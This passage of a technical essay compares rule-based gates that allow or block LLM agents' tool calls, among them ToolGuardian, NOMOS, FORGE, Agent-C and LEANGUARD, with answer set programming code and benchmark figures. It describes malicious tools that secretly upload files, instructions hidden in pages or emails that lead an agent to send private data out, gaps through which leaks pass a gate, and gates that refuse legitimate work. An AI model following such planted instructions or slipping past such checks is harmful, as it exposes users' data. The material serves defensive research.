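To catch the trap, the gate can fix the proposed action as the first step and use the solver to search for a compliant continuation, instead of checking a single plan. Adding `:- not occ(close,0).` leaves the program without an answer set, so the gate blocks the closure. The search works only if the horizon reaches the deadline. With a horizon of three steps, the solver would find no violation after the closure. If the deadline were thirty days away and the assistant made fifty calls a day, the horizon would have to be 1,500 steps.

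Searching before deployment is more practical. Once the designer knows about the trap, they can add a rule against closing an account while an unverified request is open, and the gate can apply that rule by checking a single step. Waiting needs a similar rule, such as an internal deadline of step 2 for starting the verification, because a third wait in a row also makes a violation inevitable. Neither rule is in the original rulebook, and the designer can only add rules for traps they have found.

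So far the program assumes that verification succeeds. If the customer may never log in, 45 sequences could still comply, but none is guaranteed to. A strict worst-case check would then block the assistant from verifying, although that is clearly the right first step. If the company can assume that a customer responds to at least one of three requests, verifying three times and then erasing is safe. Otherwise somebody has to change the rule, for example by suspending the deadline until the customer responds.

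## ToolGuardian: answer set rules that decide on an AI agent's tool calls

The encoder had to know what each action does in order to plan the erasure of a customer's data. But AI agents often use tools written by strangers, and a tool that converts PDF files may also send every file to the tool's author. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) puts an ASP policy between a language-model agent and its tools.

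ToolGuardian's rules are security policy and don't encode any law. Their writers could make them as strict as they liked because the rules didn't have to match a statute. An unnecessary refusal is only an inconvenience here, but under legal rules it might breach a duty. Much of the method would still carry over to legal prohibitions. A gate that enforced the GDPR would also need information on whether a tool sends personal data to outsiders, and it would derive refusals from facts, permissions and exceptions in the same way.

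ToolGuardian first decides whether an agent can use a tool, a step called vetting. The policy can reject the tool, or admit it with restrictions, with a warning or outright. The policy then allows or blocks each call depending on the task. For example, network access is normal in a task about the weather, but suspicious just after the agent has read a file of passwords.

### From a tool's behaviour to facts

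ToolGuardian's test tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An agent chooses an MCP tool by its description and cannot see the code. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare the descriptions and code of 17,030 tools and found a mismatch in 11.2%. One tool was described as converting a "local PDF file" but uploaded the file to an outside service. Another was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order on a financial exchange, but it did not ask. Such mismatches can come from outdated documentation as well as malice.

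Authors can also label tools as, for example, read-only or destructive. The standard's maintainers warn on its blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that these labels are only hints and that an untrusted tool's label may be false.

ToolGuardian therefore collects four kinds of evidence, each more expensive than the last:

| Evidence | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Description | What the author says the tool does | May be false or incomplete |
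| System calls | Files, programs and connections the tool uses | Doesn't show why |
| Trial runs with stand-in services | What the tool reads, sends and changes | Misses behaviour that the trials don't trigger |
| Source code | What the tool could do | Includes code that may never run |

The results become facts. For a PDF converter that secretly uploads files, they might include:

```
capability(pdf_tool, network_access).
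accesses_data(pdf_tool, documents).
observed_effect(pdf_tool, http_request).
effect_mismatch(pdf_tool, undeclared_network_access).
```

The last fact records that the trial runs contradicted the description. The policy separately determines whether a mismatch is a reason to reject the tool.

A missing fact about a tool's behaviour can prevent the rules from refusing the tool. For example, if a tool uploads files only on Fridays and all the trials take place on a Monday, the upload can be found only in the source code. If the tool is closed-source, the rules would have no fact from which to derive a refusal.

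### Two permitted calls and a refused sequence

Some of the rules judge each call separately. In simplified form, one of them is:

```
direct_block(I) :- call(I,Task), uses(I,Cap), controlled(Cap),
                   not permitted(Task,Cap).
```

I is a call and Cap is a capability, such as network access. Only capabilities on a controlled list need the task's express permission. This avoids the problem of the paranoid AOPL agent, which needed permission for everything and never found a plan. Because the task grants these permissions, someone other than the agent should write them.

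A harmful sequence can pass this check at every step. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads records from a database and then updates an item on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and manage projects. The task permits both calls, but together they could expose the records to outsiders. These rules, again simplified, refuse the sequence:

```
source(I) :- reads(I,D), sensitive(D).
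sink(I)   :- effect(I,http_request), effect(I,remote_mutation).

risk(W,sensitive_externalization) :-
    workflow(W), before(W,I,J), source(I), sink(J),
    not flow_allowed(W).

block(W) :- risk(W,R).
```

W is a workflow, or series of calls, and `before(W,I,J)` means that call I comes before call J. The first call, which reads the database, is a source because the records are sensitive. The second, which updates GitHub, is a sink because it sends a web request and changes something on an outside server. Nobody has recorded an exception for this workflow, so `not flow_allowed(W)` succeeds and the solver derives `block(W)`. If the agent made the calls in the reverse order, the solver would derive no risk.

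The rule depends only on the order of the calls, so it would block an update that merely marked the item as finished and contained no database record. There is a good reason for such a crude rule, because a tool's output often goes into the text the model works from and can influence everything the agent does next, as Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. Searching the outgoing message for copied records would block fewer harmless updates but could miss a paraphrase.

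*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes a related danger for agents that have access to private data, read untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page or an email, and the model may follow it and send the private data out. ToolGuardian's rule applies even when the agent hasn't read untrusted content, so it blocks more workflows than a rule that requires all three conditions.

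ToolGuardian can also stop leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Doshi and colleagues, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The appointment clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and discloses the appointment in its email to a colleague. ToolGuardian's rule would block that email if the encoder had classed calendar entries as sensitive and emails as sinks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a gate that uses similar rules to block emails, written in Datalog, a simpler logic language.

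ToolGuardian can only allow or block a call, so it can't require one, as a legal duty would. Doshi and colleagues do require some calls. Their agent must email everybody invited whenever it moves an event. This duty can conflict with a prohibition, such as a cautious policy they mention that forbids emails after the agent has listed the user's events. The agent has to list the events to find a scheduling clash, so under both rules it could move a meeting but not tell anybody. They also suggest a more flexible option, which hides unrelated events from the model before it writes the email. To allow that email, an encoder using ToolGuardian's rule would have to add an exception, because the source (listing events) would still come before the sink (sending the email).

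### Vetting sixteen tools

Ravindran and Deochake tested vetting on eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones. The malicious tools were altered versions of real open-source tools that kept the original functions and descriptions. One deleted items from GitHub projects without permission, and another sent database records to an outside server.

The table shows how the ASP rules performed as kinds of evidence were added one at a time. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of rejections that were correct with the share of malicious tools the policy rejected. For both F1 and accuracy, a restriction or a warning counts as admission.

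| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | Harmless tools restricted | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0.56 | 50% |
| + system calls | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0.77 | 81% |
| + trial runs | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0.86 | 88% |
| + source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0.82 | 81% |

Descriptions alone gave results no better than chance, which isn't surprising, since the malicious tools had kept their original descriptions. Trial runs gave the best result. With source code, the policy caught a seventh malicious tool but also rejected two harmless ones. One of these lets an agent control a computer's terminal, start programs, run code and capture the screen, which is useful to both administrators and attackers.

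The policy admitted no harmless tool without restriction at any of the four levels of evidence, a practical problem that the scores don't show. Judging from the counts, it admitted only three tools outright, all of them malicious, when it had only descriptions to go on. (Vetting admits both tools outright in the example with the database and GitHub, but that example uses a shortened policy.) With trial runs, the tested policy gave restrictions or warnings to the two malicious tools it did not reject, and it restricted all the harmless tools. The user's safety would then depend on what the restrictions prevented, but the test scored only the vetting decision.

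Ravindran and Deochake gave the same facts to a Python program and to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model. With trial runs, both matched the ASP rules' F1 of 0.86. With source code added, the model still matched the ASP rules, but the Python program rejected five harmless tools along with all eight malicious ones.

Half the tools in this test were malicious, but far fewer are in practice. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports 157 confirmed malicious skills among 98,380. A skill is a package of instructions and code that extends an agent. With tools at the richest level, the ASP rules rejected a quarter of the harmless ones and seven-eighths of the malicious ones. At those rates, they would reject about 24,600 harmless skills in that collection to catch 137 malicious ones. With trial runs, there were no false rejections among the eight harmless tools, but the true rate could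 still be around 30% given such a small sample.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *MalSkills* with a detector that combines rules with a language model. On a balanced set of 200 skills, 95% of those it flagged were malicious. When they scanned 150,108 skills from public registries, only 400 of the 620 it flagged turned out to be malicious.

### Twenty scenarios and a three-way tie

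To test decisions on individual calls, Ravindran and Deochake wrote twenty scenarios, twelve with a single call and eight with several. In one type of sequence, the agent reads credentials and then uses the network, and in another it only reads local files. The ASP rules, the Python program and the language model each classified all twenty scenarios correctly. The language model had the full policy in its prompt, including a table of risky combinations.

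Ravindran and Deochake then removed parts of the policy from the Python program and the prompt, but kept the facts the same:

| Version | Correct | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full policy (all three) | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Python without rules on combinations | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Python simplified further | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Language model without detailed rules | 15 | 1 | 4 |
| Block everything | 14 | 0 | 6 |

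The last row wasn't part of the study. The published scores imply that fourteen of the twenty scenarios should end in a refusal, so a gate that refused everything would have done nearly as well as the model without detailed rules, and better than the simplest Python version.

Without the rules on combinations, the Python program still judged each individual call correctly but allowed four harmful sequences. The study did not weaken the ASP rules in the same way. Removing the `risk` rule would presumably have a similar effect, since no other rule blocks the database example.

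All three versions scored perfectly, so the result gives no reason to choose ASP for its accuracy. The accuracy came from good facts and a complete policy, which all three had. The perfect scores are also weak evidence of how well any version would perform in use, because Ravindran and Deochake designed the small set of scenarios together with the rules. They say the result shows agreement between the policy and the programs.

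Wang and colleagues' larger test also suggests that facts matter more than the form of the rules. Their full detector caught 92 of 100 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of 100 harmless ones. Removing the attack-pattern rules changed neither figure, but removing the code analysis that supplies most of the facts reduced the number caught to 27. Without a language model to judge the context, the rules wrongly flagged 49 harmless skills, since many harmless skills also do things that look risky, such as installing software from the web.

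ASP always produces the same verdict from the same facts. The Python program does too, so this is an advantage only over the language model. Ravindran and Deochake used a setting that reduces variation in the model's answers, but did not measure how often its verdicts changed between runs.

ASP verdicts are also traceable. In the database example, `risk(W,sensitive_externalization)` gives the reason for the refusal, and a reviewer can trace it to the two calls and the missing exception. But all three versions had to give reasons in the same format, and the study did not compare how accurate or useful those reasons were. The language model used about 3,300 tokens (pieces of text) for each decision on a call. Solving the ASP program took negligible time by comparison, but writing the rules and their exceptions took considerable effort.

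Another advantage of ASP rules is that a designer can use them to search for harmful sequences of actions, as Esterhuyse and colleagues did with eFLINT, though the study did not test this. Doshi and colleagues ran such a search for their calendar agent in Alloy, a language for modelling software. The search quickly found sequences that leaked private data into an outside email when there was no policy, but with the policy in place it found none up to the length it covered.

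The simplified rules above could miss a data leak through a web search. If an agent reads a customer's record and then searches the web for the customer's name, it sends the name to an outsider. The search changes nothing on the outside server, though, so the call isn't a sink and the solver derives no risk. The full program presumably covers this case, since some of the twenty scenarios involve ordinary network requests. A designer could check by having the solver look for any workflow in which an `http_request` follows a source and `block(W)` is absent.

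## NOMOS and other gates compiled from written policies

Ravindran and Deochake wrote ToolGuardian's rules themselves, but most companies already have policies in ordinary English, such as an airline's conditions for cancelling a booking. A language model can translate these policies into rules for a gate, but it makes mistakes, and the gate then enforces the incorrect rules just as strictly.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) count these mistakes and describe a compiler that catches many of them. Their employer, Corners, has published the rules that the gate enforced but has not released the compiler. They tested NOMOS mainly on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop under a written policy. NOMOS uses a language model only to prepare the rules. At run time, its gate makes each decision in about three microseconds, without a model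 or a solver.

### From a policy document to a gate

A NOMOS rule consists of a condition and a list of tools. A prohibition blocks the tools while the condition is true, and a precondition blocks them until it is true. For example, the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a prohibition on the tool `update_reservation_flights` with the condition `cabin_is_basic_economy`.

Prohibitions and preconditions treat missing facts differently. The prohibition lets the call through if the cabin hasn't been recorded, whereas a precondition of consent blocks the call unless the customer's consent is on record. Preconditions are therefore the preferred type in NOMOS for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

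The compiler works in four passes:

1. PARSE splits the document into clauses.
2. EXTRACT has a language model propose rules for each clause, five times over. The model has to choose conditions from a fixed list that a person has prepared.
3. RESOLVE, an ordinary program, repairs or rejects proposals that cannot work. A vote then removes those that appeared in only a minority of the five runs.
4. MATERIALIZE writes out the remaining rules with the sentences they came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

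RESOLVE needs only the tools' names, their arguments and two short tables, and does not reread the policy. The tables list which tools can satisfy each condition and which arguments each condition depends on.

The gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, not from the agent's claims, so an agent cannot get a payment approved by saying that the customer has agreed to it. This removes the agent's incentive to leave out or invent facts, but the gate still depends on the company's records being correct.

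A customer's confirmation covers one attempted change. In one conversation, a customer confirmed a booking, but the agent's first attempt to make it failed because of a formatting error. When the agent tried again, the gate blocked it because the failed attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent then transferred the customer to a human instead of asking them to confirm again.

### Rules that could never work

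The shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer first, by looking them up by email or by name and zip code. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked all tools until the customer was authenticated. In ASP it would be:

```
violated(authenticate,T) :- occ(A,T), not holds(authenticated,T).
```

`A` stands for any action, including the two lookups that authenticate customers, so the gate would have refused every call in every conversation. RESOLVE finds this defect by comparing the tools that a rule blocks with the tools that can satisfy its condition. It then removes the two lookups from the blocked list and leaves the rest of the rule unchanged.

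Other proposals failed in different ways. One required the customer's confirmation before the agent could check a flight's status. Another required authentication, for which the airline has no tool. Five attached a clause about travel insurance to the tool for changing flights, but that tool lacks the argument the clause's condition depends on.

A missing argument can also disable a prohibition. In a separate set of tests, a rule never blocked an email because it depended on an argument called `recipient`, but the email tool's argument was called `recipients`.

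The table shows what happened to all the proposals:

| Outcome | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 79 | 53 |
| Merged with a duplicate | 42 | 45 |
| Rejected: covered all tools and could not be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Rejected: depended on an argument the tool lacks | 8 | 0 |
| Rejected: no tool could ever satisfy it | 5 | 0 |
| Rejected: appeared in too few runs | 3 | 1 |
| Kept | 10 | 5 |

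Most of the lost proposals were duplicates, as expected from five runs over the same document. But 29 of the 79 airline proposals and 7 of the 53 retail ones had a structural defect, counting those that RESOLVE repaired. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks on a second batch of proposals, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function. A frontier model made some of the same mistakes, including writing an authentication rule that would have blocked all 14 airline tools.

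RESOLVE checks for deadlocks one rule at a time, so it misses those that two rules cause together. Suppose that an agent must record a customer's consent before looking them up, and must look them up before recording consent. Neither rule blocks the tool that satisfies its own condition, but the agent can do neither. A few more lines would find this:

```
needs(find_user, consented).
needs(record_consent, identified).
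gives(find_user, identified).
gives(record_consent, consented).

reached(F) :- gives(A,F), needs(A,G), reached(G).
stuck(A)   :- needs(A,G), not reached(G).
```

Each condition can be reached only after the other, so the solver derives neither and reports both tools as `stuck`. (The program assumes that each tool has a single requirement.)

### A rule that blocked ordinary work

A rule can also run without errors and still misstate the policy. While developing NOMOS, Yu and colleagues compiled a telecom company's policy, which tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The compiler produced a rule that prohibits requesting payment while a bill is overdue. The rule passed every structural check, since the tool it names exists and its condition can be true or false.

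They found the mistake by applying the rule to recorded conversations in which an agent had worked without a gate. In the conversations that ended successfully, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). The same condition applied to the tool for restoring a suspended phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. Deleting the whole rule would therefore have removed a useful restriction along with the harmful one.

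Such a replay takes almost no effort, and most companies have records of past work that they could use. However, it detects only rules that block too much, because a rule that never blocks anything will pass. Nguyen and colleagues found that faulty translations of the GDPR tended to permit too much.

### Fewer violations, fewer changes

To measure compliance on τ²-bench, Yu and colleagues wrote separate rules by hand for 16 clauses of the airline policy and 11 of the retail policy. They applied these to every call that changed the database. The agent was Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open-weight model:

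| Measure | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 250 | 250 | 456 | 456 |
| Changes made | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Violating changes | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Compliant changes | 119 | 113 | 423 | 542 |
| Task success | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Success without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

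The gate cut the number of changes to airline bookings by two thirds, but compliant changes fell only from 119 to 113, and in retail they increased. The gate therefore lowered the violation rate without preventing many compliant changes.

With a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, the gate did stop almost all database changes. Across 250 airline conversations, they fell from 413 to 28, and the compliant ones fell from 54 to 26. Task success still rose from 22.8% to 46.8% (117 conversations), and at least 89 of these successes must have involved no database change. Many of the airline tasks evidently count turning the customer down as a success, which favours a gate that refuses a lot.

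The gate also made the Gemma agent more consistent. Its chance of succeeding in all five attempts at the same airline task rose from 20% to 32%. With only 50 airline tasks, the improvement was statistically significant for two, three or four attempts but not for one or five. The small drop in retail was not significant.

Part of the safety result depends on how one reads the confirmation clause. The hand-written rules require a new "yes" for every change. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the violation rate falls with the gate from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for retail. On that reading, the gain in violation-free retail success shrinks from 6.8 percentage points to 0.7.

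Using a language model as the judge would not have avoided the problem. A frontier model and the hand-written rules agreed on only about half of 160 sampled changes. Of the 77 disagreements, 43 were about what confirmation requires. In another 30, the model got the facts wrong. For example, it rejected cancellations made 23 hours after booking, although the policy allows 24. Three others exposed gaps in the hand-written rules, which Yu and colleagues then filled.

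More than half of the 40 remaining retail violations came from two clauses that the compiler had not turned into rules. One restricts where refunds can go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for itself. The compiler had proposed rules for only 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy and 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy. A clause without a rule produces no refusals, so the gate's log does not show that the rule is missing.

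The gate also refused some permitted calls. The airline lets passengers with basic economy tickets upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights, but the tool for changing flights also handles upgrades, and the rule about basic economy blocked both. The reference rules had the same flaw and counted such upgrades as violations. In ASP, the exception would take one extra condition:

```
violated(basic_economy,T) :- occ(update_flights(R),T),
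                             basic_economy(R), not cabin_only(R,T).
```

In separate tests, the gate also stopped most harmful calls that instructions hidden in documents had induced, along with some legitimate ones.

### Rules about earlier events

NOMOS represents past events as a few current facts, such as whether the customer is authenticated, while other gates let rules refer to the history directly.

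*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes FORGE, which records messages, tool calls and results in a graph and links each one to whatever may have influenced it. Its Datalog rules can follow these links back any number of steps. In one test, a coding agent could upload its changes only after security scans had covered every recent edit, which can't be checked from a record of whether a scan had ever run.

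ToolGuardian's rules use only the order of calls. For a single agent, FORGE's graph adds little beyond that order, because it treats each message as depending on the whole conversation so far. The graph is more useful when several agents work at once. If one agent has read a customer's file, ToolGuardian's rule could block an email that another agent sends later in the same workflow, while FORGE could establish that the file did not influence the email.

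FORGE's test on τ²-bench used the stronger models Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the gate, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. Most of the airline gain came from GPT-5.2, while Gemini did slightly worse with the gate. FORGE intervened in only 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and model, and average success in those 33 rose by 31 percentage points.

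*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, whose rules concern the order of calls. A `Before` rule can require the agent to look up a customer before opening an order, and can also require that the order belongs to that customer. An `After` rule creates a duty, such as closing a file after opening it. If the agent ends a session without performing a duty, Agent-C marks the session as an error, but it cannot make the agent perform the duty.

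Before each call, Agent-C uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true together. The solver searches for a continuation of the session that would satisfy every rule. This is similar to the search in the data-erasure example, where closing a customer's account made verification impossible. However, Agent-C's rules do not describe what the tools do. Unless somebody added a rule that verification needs an open account, the solver would treat verification as still possible after the closure, and Agent-C would allow it to go ahead.

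On τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, GPT-5 followed the airline policy in 71% of conversations without Agent-C and in all of them with it. The share of tasks it completed without a violation rose from 38% to 43%. In retail, compliance rose from 92% to 100% and violation-free completion from 71% to 74%. Perfect compliance is unsurprising if it is measured against the same rules that the gate enforces. NOMOS was measured against a separate standard, which revealed the clauses that its compiler had missed. With Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, Agent-C increased the average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds.

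Neither Agent-C nor FORGE has a convenient way to write "within 72 hours". Datalog rules can compare timestamps, as the GDPR program did with its numbered hours, but the person encoding the rules has to write the comparisons by hand.

### What a proof covers

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses policies written in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. A policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions. An action needs at least one permit, must meet every applicable requirement, and must not fall under any prohibition. Rules can refer to the previous event, to anything that has ever happened, or to a condition that has held since some event, and can limit these to a period of time.

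The central proof shows that the gate allows a call only if the policy allows it. Lean checks the proof once, when the policy is built, so nothing has to be proved during a conversation. The proof does not show that the policy matches the company's English document. A language model drafted the τ²-bench rules and people corrected them, so a clause that both overlooked would remain unenforced.

LEANGUARD treats missing information more strictly than ASP does by default. If a rule needs an order's status and the record has none, the gate refuses the call, even if the rule uses the status only in a negated condition. Under this approach, a missing `aware(H)` in the GDPR program would have caused a refusal instead of removing the duty.

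The researchers tested five Qwen models on τ²-bench. The agents made at least 33 forbidden calls in 1,390 conversations without the gate and none with it. When the feedback said only that a call had been blocked, task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9%. When it also included the broken rule and a hint, success was 70.9%, not significantly lower than without the gate. The fuller feedback also reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents repeated the same mistake less often. An ASP gate would need violation atoms to give this kind of feedback.

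*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses an SMT solver to look for gaps in the policy itself. A language model drafts the policy, and the solver searches for a combination of facts under which the policy would allow a call that a stated safety requirement forbids. If it finds one, the model revises the policy and the solver searches again. Because the facts have a limited number of possible values, the search can cover all combinations, but it checks only the stated requirements.

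ActGov does not need a solver at run time. A language model supplies some of the facts, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted document. The same facts always produce the same verdict, but the model may get the facts it supplies wrong.

Its policies also transferred badly to new work. On one set of tasks, an agent succeeded 77% of the time without a gate, 60% with a policy developed on similar tasks, and 10% with a policy developed on another set. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive refusals on unfamiliar tasks. A company that reuses one department's gate in another should therefore expect many unnecessary refusals until it adapts the policy.

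### When a simpler checker is enough

The gates differ in how much work they do before a call and in what they offer after a refusal:

| Gate | Form of the rules | Work before each call | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | A condition and a list of tools | Looks up the condition | Names the rule; the agent tries again |
| FORGE | Datalog over a graph of events | Derives allow or deny | Gives a reason; the agent tries again |
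| Agent-C | Before and after rules | Runs an SMT solver | Has the model generate another call |
| LEANGUARD | Permits, requirements and prohibitions in Lean | Runs the compiled policy | Names the rule and gives a hint |
| ActGov | Rules over a fixed set of facts | A model supplies some facts, then fixed rules decide | Blocks the call |
| An ASP gate | Rules with defaults, choices and penalties | Runs an ASP solver | Can search for a compliant plan |

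NOMOS's format is enough for a rule that depends on one condition and restricts particular tools, such as a limit of five passengers per booking. It is fast, and a manager can read it. Datalog works better when the condition needs several steps of reasoning, as with an approval that passes through two supervisors.

Datalog gates such as FORGE use stratified negation, so no conclusion can depend on its own absence, directly or through other rules. This guarantees exactly one result, and the time to compute it grows at most polynomially with the number of facts. Most of the rules in the earlier examples meet this restriction. With small changes in notation, a Datalog program could check the five-step invoice plan, apply the ten GDPR rules or find the deadlock between `find_user` and `record_consent`. This fits ToolGuardian's results, in which a Python program with the full policy made the same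 decisions on calls as the ASP rules.

A company probably doesn't need ASP for the gate itself, and could use something simpler, if the facts are known, the encoder has decided how to interpret every rule, and somebody else has proposed the plan. It may still prefer ASP if it also wants to search the same rules for problems before deployment.

### When answer set programming earns its place

Datalog can express an isolated exception, such as the one for cabin upgrades, just as well as ASP can. ASP is easier to justify when many rules override one another. In both FORGE and LEANGUARD, a prohibition always overrides a permission, so the encoder has to add an exception to every prohibition it affects, including any written later. In AOPL-P, a rule's author can instead state that one rule takes priority over another, and general rules about priorities then determine which one applies. These general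 rules are not stratified, because whether one rule applies can depend on another not applying, so FORGE's kind of Datalog could not run them without changes.

Conflicting norms are a stronger reason to use ASP. If two rules require an order to have different statuses before the agent can use the same tool, the NOMOS compiler detaches the tool from both rules, so neither restricts it. Letting prohibitions override other rules is safer, but it doesn't help when two duties conflict or when one rule requires what another forbids. An ASP program can report such a conflict or rank the options, as in the taxi example.

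ASP can also consider several readings of an unclear clause at once, as with the "sufficient distance" for overtaking. The confirmation clause has only two readings, so a company could get the same result by running a simpler checker twice. Five such clauses would give 32 combinations, which are easier to handle with a solver.

The last reason is to find a lawful alternative. Suppose a customer paid by card and wants a refund to PayPal, but the shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card:

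```
method(paypal; card; gift_card).
original(card).

1 { refund(M) : method(M) } 1.
:- refund(M), not original(M), M != gift_card.
```

The program has two answer sets, one with a refund to the card and the other with a refund to the gift card. The agent can offer both to the customer. It should not pick one itself, because a customer who cannot get the refund through PayPal may prefer to keep the goods.

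A simple loop would do the same job for three payment methods. LEANGUARD includes such a search, which tries small changes to a refused call and proves that the policy allows the result. Sankar and colleagues ran it on recorded refusals after the experiments. It found an allowed version for 88 of 252 calls that the gate had refused because of their arguments, typically in two milliseconds. In 64 of the 88, the repair was a refund to the original payment method.

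However, most of the 1,613 calls that the gate refused under the policy needed either an earlier step, such as authenticating the customer, or the customer's approval, rather than a new argument. An ASP planner could return the missing steps in order, for example "authenticate, open the order, ask for confirmation, refund". The encoder would have to describe each tool's effects and allow for a customer who says no. This is considerably more work than writing the prohibitions, and is worthwhile mainly if agents often get stuck after a refusal. Without such a planner, agents that received the broken rule and a hint recovered from only about 9% of the actions LEANGUARD denied.

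### Company policies compared with statutes

Company policies are easier to encode than statutes, partly because many of their terms correspond to fields in the company's own database. A program can look up whether an order is "delivered", but deciding whether a controller is "aware" of a data breach takes judgement. The τ²-bench policies also give definite numbers, such as 24 hours for cancelling a booking.

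A company can also ask the policy's author what an unclear sentence means, or rewrite the sentence. For another test, Yu and colleagues wrote a bank's security policy that required a separate confirmation for every change, then revised it when it blocked legitimate tasks. Someone encoding the GDPR can't change the text and may wait years for a court to settle its meaning.

The company also controls the tools, so it can make a rule easier to check. Kamath and colleagues gave their agents an extra tool that only records the customer's approval of an action. A rule can then require a call to that tool. The call does not prove that the customer approved, and LEANGUARD's design has customers confirm on a separate screen that shows the exact action.

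People often write company policies less carefully than statutes, and policies for AI agents mix rules with advice. One sentence in the retail policy tells the agent to make sure that all items are "collected into a list before making the tool call!!!" NOMOS turned this sentence into a rule that compares numbers of items, though the policy's writer may have meant it only as a reminder. The airline policy requires the agent to list the details of an action before asking for confirmation. None of NOMOS's rules checks this list, because the gate controls only tool calls, not what the agent writes to the customer.

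The law also limits how a company can interpret its policy. If a statute gave passengers a right to cancel that the airline's policy left out, the gate would refuse those cancellations and log each refusal as correct. To prevent this, someone has to encode the statutory right and give it priority over the policy, which brings back the difficulties of translating a statute.
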